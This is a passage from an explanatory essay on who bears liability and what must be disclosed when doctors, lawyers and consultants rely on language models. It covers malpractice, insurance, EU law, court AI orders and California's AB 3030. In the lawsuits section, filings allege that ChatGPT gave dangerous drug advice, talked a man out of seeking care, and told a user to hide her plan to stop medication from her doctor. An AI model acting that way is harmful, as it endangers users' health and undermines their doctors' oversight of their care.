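The order in which the radiologist worked also affected verdicts. In a follow-up with 282 participants, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% found against a radiologist who looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases. Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer may therefore protect doctors from adverse verdicts as well as from automation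 bias, though a second reading takes time that many don't have.

In all these experiments, people judged short written cases individually, without deliberating or hearing opposing experts. Most real malpractice claims settle, but lawyers settle based on what they expect a jury would do. If lawyers expect juries to punish doctors for disagreeing with AI, doctors will have a reason to defer to it or to order extra scans whenever it flags a possible problem. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, points out that patients then bear the anxiety and cost of follow-up tests.

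### Could it become negligent not to use a model?

The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two barges sank in a storm off the Atlantic coast while being towed by tugs that had no working radios, so the tug captains could not hear the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but a federal appeals court held the owners of these tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a new device.

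Hand later expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose checking a prescription with a model costs $2 and, in every 10,000 prescriptions, prevents one serious bleed that would cost $100,000. The expected benefit is $10 per prescription, so leaving out the check looks negligent. But if the model also causes one such bleed in every 10,000 prescriptions by leading doctors to change correct doses, the net benefit is zero.

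Courts have usually deferred more to doctors than to tug owners, letting medical custom define the standard of care. Tobia and colleagues note that some American jurisdictions have moved towards asking what a reasonable physician would do, which makes Hand's argument easier to apply. They also expect the legal incentive to accept AI advice to grow as its use becomes common.

Doctors do not seem to have reached that point. The 18 American and European surgeons in Gerke's focus groups did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so. The radiologist Saurabh Jha told MDedge that if AI becomes standard for finding blood clots in the lung, a doctor who misses one without using it could one day face legal risk. The American Bazaar's *The malpractice question with AI is not what the doctor did* correctly objects that the law has never required doctors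 to use every available tool, but the owners of the *T.J. Hooper* were still held liable for not having working radios.

A better objection is that there is little evidence from real care. Mourão and Juliasse cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which 1,048 used data from real patients and only 19 were prospective randomised trials. Microsoft's diagnostic results, which would impress a jury, come from simulated cases.

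The apixaban patient could use Hand's argument without mentioning language models. A simple program that checks age, weight and creatinine against the drug's label would have caught the error. If other hospitals had such a program and this one didn't, the hospital's negligence may be easier to prove from the missing program than from anything about the model.

### What suits exist so far?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a doctor was negligent for following a language model's advice. The best-known suits over a chatbot's medical advice are against OpenAI and involve people who used ChatGPT themselves. The facts below are allegations from the court filings.

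- In May, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued over his overdose. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug, and suggested he could add Benadryl.
- In July, Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued over a nearly fatal blood clot in the lung. He says that ChatGPT talked him out of seeking care, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. The suit accuses OpenAI of negligence and of practising medicine without a licence.
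- In November, Gueta (2026), in *Don't Tell the Doctor*, reported in Hebrew on a suit by the parents of a 31-year-old engineer from Seattle. They say she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her epilepsy medicine, and that it told her to hide the plan from her doctor.

The Next Web describes the Winters case as reportedly the first of its kind, but the Nelson family sued over drug advice two months earlier.

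OpenAI cannot use the learned intermediary defence in the Winters case, because no doctor stood between ChatGPT and the user. The company says ChatGPT is not a doctor. A court may have to decide how long a warning remains effective. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports the allegation that ChatGPT first told Winters to see a physician, but later dropped that advice and suggested specific drugs. A ruling against OpenAI would only partly help the apixaban patient, since the developer in that case could still blame the doctor.

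The prominent rulings against lawyers, from *Mata* to *Lnu*, impose sanctions, and none awards a client damages for negligence. The clients in *Couvrette*, the Oregon winery dispute, clearly lost something when the judge dismissed their claims, but to recover damages from their lawyers, they would still have to show that those claims would have succeeded.

### Will an insurer pay?

A doctor's malpractice insurer normally pays the damages and the cost of defending the suit. If the policy excludes claims involving AI, the doctor is just as liable but has to pay personally, and the patient may collect only part of the award.

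Some insurers have started to write such exclusions. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of business policy, including errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. General liability insurance covers accidents such as a visitor's fall and is separate from malpractice cover, so these exclusions would not by themselves leave the apixaban doctor uninsured. Many older malpractice policies don't mention AI, so insurers and policyholders could dispute whether they cover errors involving it. Lawyers' policies also commonly exclude fines and sanctions, even when they cover a client's losses.

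Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy for companies whose AI tools perform worse than they did when Armilla assessed them. This protects a hospital if a model deteriorates. But if a model gave the wrong dose for one patient in 1,000 when it was assessed and still does, the policy might not cover a resulting injury.

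### What changes in the European Union?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but listed it for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme. Xu argues that this makes the product directive and national negligence law more important.

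Suppose the apixaban patient lived in Germany and the hospital used a model released in 2027. The patient would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the bleed, but not that the developer was careless. A court could order the developer to disclose evidence. It could also presume the defect or the causal link if the patient showed that it was likely and technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. The developer could not use its contract to limit what it owes the patient.

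The patient could still lose. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the developer could argue that nobody expects a language model to be right every time. The developer could also cite a statement in the directive's preamble that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong dose is merely information or evidence that the software is defective. The second reading seems more natural because the software generated the dose from this patient's own record.

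The directive helps a lawyer's client much less. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, which is usually the only harm a client suffers from a bad brief.

### Who should pay?

Most reform proposals try to move some of the cost away from the doctor. In November, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for the errors of any product they require doctors to use, and AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October framework also targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts.

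The AMA's argument is good when an employer imposes the tool and the doctor cannot see the data behind its advice. But the doctor in the apixaban case could see everything needed to find the mistake. Shielding that doctor from liability would remove a reason to check the label, and would leave the patient worse off unless the law also made it easier to sue someone else.

**Enterprise liability** would make the hospital pay for negligent care on its premises, even if it doesn't employ the doctor. The patient would have a single defendant, which can test models, set workloads and bargain with vendors. It would also be harder for the hospital to shift blame onto a doctor who had little control over the failure. Xu objects that hospitals often lack the technical ability to find or prevent faults in a model they did not build. They could still refuse to buy a model whose developer won't disclose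 test results or share the cost of errors, but a small clinic has little bargaining power.

**Shared liability** would divide the cost according to what each party controlled. In Xu's version, the hospital is mainly responsible for administrative tools, while the doctor and developer share responsibility for advisory tools. Patients can bring strict liability claims against the developer of a system that acts without meaningful human review. For advisory tools, some liability moves to the developer if the output was wrong and potentially harmful, it contained fabricated support, and a competent clinician could not feasibly have verified it in normal working conditions.

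The apixaban case clearly meets the first two conditions but probably not the third, even though Xu uses it to show why reform is necessary. Xu also suggests reviewing whether an advisory tool is really autonomous if doctors accept more than 95% of its advice. A tool that is right 97% of the time would exceed that threshold even if doctors caught every mistake. Xu presents the threshold as a starting point that needs testing.

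Dividing the blame after an injury is slow and expensive, and the patient may have to wait while the defendants argue. Mourão and Juliasse propose that hospitals assign responsibility beforehand, in a charter that names a responsible person at the vendor, the hospital and the clinical department for each foreseeable kind of failure. For the apixaban model, the charter would have named who was responsible for wrong doses before any patient received one. Nobody has tested such a charter in practice, and it would not by itself entitle a patient to compensation.

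**No-fault funds** would pay injured patients without determining who was careless. New Zealand already compensates many treatment injuries this way, and the United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. A levy on medical AI could finance a similar fund. Patients with small claims would gain most, because few lawyers will sue three defendants over a modest injury. But the fund would still have to decide whether the wrong dose or the patient's condition caused the bleed. Xu also warns that a fund could weaken developers' incentive to prevent errors. A levy that rose with each model's record of injuries would restore some of that incentive, provided hospitals logged which model had given the advice.

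## Must a professional say that a model was used?

The apixaban patient can blame a language model for the wrong dose only after learning that the hospital used one. Professionals may have to make three kinds of statement about a model, at different times. Disclosure means saying beforehand that a model contributed to the work, certification means vouching that somebody checked the work, and correction means admitting an error after finding one.

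A professional can disclose the use of a model, check its output or correct its errors without doing the others. The lawyer for the dismissed warehouse worker could state on the first page of a brief that ChatGPT helped write it, and still cite an invented case. Another lawyer could check every citation in a ChatGPT draft and never mention ChatGPT. Few people dispute the duty to correct errors, which is part of the duty of candour. The lawyers in *Lnu* failed to meet it. Courts and legislators disagree mostly about disclosure.

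### What do judges ask lawyers to disclose?

Many American judges set their own rules through standing orders, which are instructions that apply to every case before them. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 such orders on AI in February 2024, from about 2% of more than 1,600 federal trial judges. Most of the orders let lawyers use AI if they disclosed what it had produced and certified that the content was accurate.

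There appears to be no newer count of judges. The closest substitute is the law firm Ropes & Gray's database, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*. In June 2026 it had 145 entries that required disclosure, verification or both, 357 that urged caution and five that banned AI. These figures can't be compared with the 23 orders from 2024 because the database also covers state courts and individual court decisions.

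The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, quotes several rules from around the world in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). Yeary (2026) lists American orders that require a human to check the AI's work. The table lists the rules from most to least demanding.

| Court or judge | What lawyers must do |
|---|---|
| Magistrate Judge Arteaga, Pennsylvania | Disclose AI use, the tool, how they used it and which passages it wrote, and certify every citation |
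| Northern District of Texas | Disclose AI use on the brief's first page, and identify the passages if the judge asks |
| Magistrate Judge Caraballo, Pennsylvania | Certify that they checked whatever AI wrote |
| Florida state courts, since June 2026 | State that the authorities exist and are accurately cited, whether or not they used AI |
| Singapore | Declare that they followed the court's AI guidance, if the court asks |
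| England, as proposed in October 2026 | Name the lawyer who takes responsibility |

Caraballo's order also works as a disclosure rule, because only lawyers who used AI have to certify anything. Florida's rule requires a statement with every filing, so the judge can't tell from it whether the lawyer used AI.

In January 2026, Florida's Eleventh Judicial Circuit, which covers Miami, ordered anyone who used generative AI on a filing to say so on the document, according to Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*. The state's Supreme Court replaced local orders of this kind five months later. In Illinois, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes withdrew his own order after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome (Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*). But Arteaga and a Colorado judge, John Kane, added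 certification requirements in 2025, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*.

Even lawyers who want to comply may not know what they have to disclose. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that many orders confuse AI in general with generative AI. Read literally, an order about "AI" could cover a grammar checker. Ropes & Gray reads an order by Judge Broderick in New York as possibly requiring disclosure of generative AI use at any stage of preparing a document except research, and a lawyer who omits the certificate risks sanctions. The National Law Review adds that New York has no statewide or district-wide rule, so lawyers have to look up each judge's requirements.

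### Is a signature enough?

The Civil Justice Council thinks that a lawyer's name on a court document is usually enough, without a declaration that AI was used. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council's final report, published in October 2026, rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in their own court documents or to name their tools, because they already answer for those documents. In its interim report, the council also argued that declarations could lead to more questions and delay, and that it may soon be difficult to say when a lawyer has used AI because it is becoming part of ordinary legal software. Guidance issued to English judges in 2025 says that if lawyers use AI responsibly, there is "no reason why a legal representative ought to refer to its use", though this depends on context. The council's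 proposals will not become rules until another committee writes them into a practice direction.

A judge also learns less from a disclosure as AI use spreads. Suppose one brief in 1,000 contains a fake case, all the fakes come from AI, and every lawyer discloses honestly. If a tenth of briefs involve AI, one in 100 of the disclosed briefs contains a fake, so disclosure helps a judge decide which briefs to check. If 70% of briefs involve AI, the figure is one in 700, not much higher than the rate for all briefs.

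The main reply is that signatures have not stopped lawyers from filing fake citations. A separate statement about AI use may remind a busy lawyer to check. It can also make dishonesty easier to prove, because a lawyer who knowingly writes "no AI was used" after using it has lied, while one who overlooked a fake case may only have been careless. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, wants new transparency rules alongside training and good governance, according to the New Law Journal.

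For briefs, the council has the better argument. Anyone can check a brief against its sources, whoever or whatever wrote it. Lawyers also cannot disclose AI use they don't know about, and the co-signers in the Kansas patent case did not know a colleague had used it. Florida's statement would still have applied to them, and it is as good a reminder to check as a disclosure would be.

### Why treat witnesses differently?

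The value of a witness statement depends on where the words came from, so readers cannot check it in the same way. The council therefore wants witnesses of fact to declare that no AI tool "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Its aim, quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), is to ensure that people give evidence in their own words.

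In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for "the most tear-jerking" victim statement, one that would achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) recounts the case from a Guardian report. The report also cites a Bureau of Investigative Journalism search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. Even if every fact in a statement prepared this way were true, it would mislead the judge about how the witness had expressed herself.

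The word "influenced" may be too broad. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could count. For example, a witness might ask a chatbot to put two years of emails in order before writing a statement alone. New South Wales has a narrower test, which requires a statement to say that AI was not used to generate its content. That test is easier to apply, but it could miss cases where a chatbot's summary has changed a witness's memory.

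Under the council's proposal, expert witnesses could use AI but would have to give enough detail about it for the other side to test their evidence. That makes sense because an expert's opinion depends on a method, which may include a model. A judge has since told experts to be open about their AI use, as So (2026) reports in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*.

### What does California require doctors to tell patients?

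California's AB 3030, in force since January 1, 2025, applies when health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's clinical information (California Legislature, *AB-3030 Health care services*, 2024). Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Audio messages must give the notice at the start and the end. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills (Morgan Lewis, 2024).

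California Health and Safety Code § 1339.75 does not require notice that a model was used if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption while considering the bill (Medical Board of California, 2024). The exemption is sensible because it gives a clinic that wants to avoid the notice a reason to have a clinician review the message before the patient receives it.

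But the exemption relies on the quality of the review. Suppose software drafts 1,000 replies and 50 contain a serious error. If the clinic sends them automatically, patients receive all 50 errors with a notice. If doctors review the replies first but miss two thirds of the errors, as in the patient-message simulation by Biro and colleagues, patients receive about 33 errors without a notice. The replies are safer on average, but the patients who receive those errors have lost a reason to question them.

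A doctor who approves a reply without reading it does not qualify for the exemption, but the patient cannot tell, because the message looks the same as one a doctor wrote or read carefully. Metnick, a health care lawyer, advises clinics to make sure that review does not become a formality, and reports concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security. The state's medical boards can act against doctors who break the law, but Duane Morris (2024) notes that the law lists no specific penalties.

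California could require a notice on every message drafted by AI that names the clinician who reviewed it. Patients would then still be warned when the review was poor. But some clinics might stop reviewing drafts, because a review would no longer exempt them from the notice.

AB 3030 also doesn't cover much of what doctors do with AI. A doctor who gets a treatment idea from OpenEvidence and explains it to the patient in person has not sent an AI-generated message. This may partly explain why few patients know about doctors' AI use. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults, and only 16% said a health care provider had ever used AI in their care. Another 37% thought none had, and 46% didn't know. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) contrasts the 16% with the AMA's survey, in which 72% of physicians named at least one use of AI. The two figures measure different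 things, since a doctor who uses AI to summarise research may not use it for every patient.

Patients disagree about whether they need to know that a doctor used AI. In interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared AI to a plumber's tools and saw no benefit in hearing about it. Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. The plumber comparison works for software that tidies up a letter, but it is weaker when the model has suggested the diagnosis, because the patient might want a second opinion from someone who reached a view without the model.

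### Who tells the buyer of a consultant's report?

Consultants generally need no licence to give business advice, and most of their reports never go before a judge. In June 2026, Hale wrote in *A major KPMG report on AI* that a report from the consulting and accounting firm KPMG was full of AI hallucinations. GPTZero warned that false citations were becoming more common, though it sells software for detecting AI-written text and so benefits from that concern.

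Clients can write their own rules into the contract. A government department could require a consultant to say where it used a model, have a named person certify that they opened every source, and correct any errors at its own expense. Certification would probably protect the department best, because false references damage a report whether a model or a person introduced them.

### What does honesty cost a doctor?

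Doctors who disclose AI use may lose patients. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 American adults three invented advertisements for family doctors. Each participant was randomly assigned advertisements either for doctors who used AI for diagnosis and treatment or for doctors who never did. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data in November 2025.

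Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were also less willing to book an appointment or follow the doctor's treatment plan, and more likely to want a second opinion. For booking, the AI statement explained about 7% of the variation in ratings. The size of the gap can be estimated from the study's test statistic, F, and its degrees of freedom, df, which are close to the number of participants:

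d ≈ 2 × √(F ÷ df) = 2 × √(79.40 ÷ 1,022) ≈ 0.56

The two groups' averages were therefore a little over half a standard deviation apart. If the ratings were normally distributed and you picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw the AI advertisement would be less willing to book about 65% of the time. The effect on what participants would pay was much smaller, accounting for about 1% of the variation. Most of the effects were stronger among people under 45, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

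A real doctor would probably lose less than this by disclosing. Few doctors advertise that they never use AI, so the usual alternative to disclosure is silence. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, trust was highest when the doctor explicitly renounced AI, which suggests that some of the gap comes from the extra trust patients place in doctors who renounce it. But *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 1,276 adults, compared disclosure with silence and still found that average willingness to book fell, from 3.61 points to 3.32 when an advertisement mentioned AI for administration and to 3.15 when it mentioned AI for treatment. Neither experiment with advertisements tested patients who already knew their doctor.

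How people judge a doctor who consults an AI also depends on whether the AI agrees. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor who asked an AI system for a second opinion. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed, but saw more uncertainty and thought the doctor lazier when it disagreed. A doctor who can choose when to mention AI therefore has a reason to mention it only when it agrees, which would mislead patients about how often it does.

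### Which rules would make concealment less attractive?

Suppose, for illustration, that telling patients about AI use costs a practice $2,000 a year in lost bookings, and that a practice that doesn't tell them has a 2% chance each year of being found out. Staying silent then saves money unless the penalty exceeds $100,000 ($2,000 ÷ 0.02). This is why a disclosure rule with weak enforcement mostly penalises honest doctors.

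| Rule | Effect on the incentive to conceal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone discloses AI use | Silence brings no advantage if everyone complies | Hard to enforce, and uninformative once most people use AI |
| Everyone certifies their work, with or without AI | Nobody needs to hide AI use | Patients and courts don't learn where the words came from |
| Notice unless a professional reviewed the work | A clinic can avoid the notice through review | A careless review also avoids it |
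| Lighter penalties for prompt admission | Reporting an error can cost less than hiding it | The professional has to find the error first |

Universal disclosure could shrink the penalty that Reis and colleagues measured, because patients would see the same notice at most practices. But if the notice makes patients follow treatment plans less closely, some will be worse off. Explaining what the doctor checked might reduce that effect, though neither advertisement experiment tested this.

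Lighter penalties for admitting a mistake affect a later decision, which is whether to own up after finding one. Suppose a lawyer finds an invented case in a brief already filed with the court. Somebody else has a 20% chance of noticing it, and the fine after a cover-up would be $15,000, as it was for each lawyer in *Whiting*. Keeping quiet then has an expected cost of $3,000, so a lawyer who thinks only about money will own up if that costs less. If the case supports a routine point that few people would check, the chance of discovery might be 5%, and owning up would have to cost less than $750. Because admission also brings embarrassment and the risk of losing the client, the fine for it would have to be lower still. The discount for admission therefore has to be large, or the penalty for concealment much heavier.

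Judges already tend to be more lenient with lawyers who promptly admit an error, but they decide case by case, so a lawyer who has just found one cannot be sure how a judge will respond. Rule 11 offers more predictable protection by allowing 21 days to withdraw a document, but that period starts only once an opponent has noticed the problem and served a motion.

A court could extend the same protection to lawyers who report their own errors first. They would withdraw the citation, explain how it got there and pay for any work the other side had done in response. In return, the court would not fine them for a first error. The sooner lawyers admitted the error, the less they would pay, because the opponent would have spent less time on the false case. Limiting the offer to a first error would stop lawyers from filing unchecked briefs and relying on an apology.

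Courts can impose penalties other than fines. In January 2026, Judge Mark Kearney in Pennsylvania punished two lawyers over at least eight invented citations. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one had to pay $4,000 to a legal charity, while the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers as a lesson. A similar sharing requirement for lawyers who report their own errors would help others avoid the same mistake, as long as fear of embarrassment didn't stop lawyers from reporting.

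Lighter penalties would do less in medicine, because few people can discover a false note. A doctor who notices an invented chest examination in a note signed last month should correct it and tell the patient if it could affect their care. The General Medical Council already considers whether a doctor has put things right. But if the chance of discovery is close to zero, even a mild consequence for admitting the error gives the doctor a reason to stay silent. Hospitals could raise that chance by comparing a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, and could promise not to discipline doctors who had already reported the errors.
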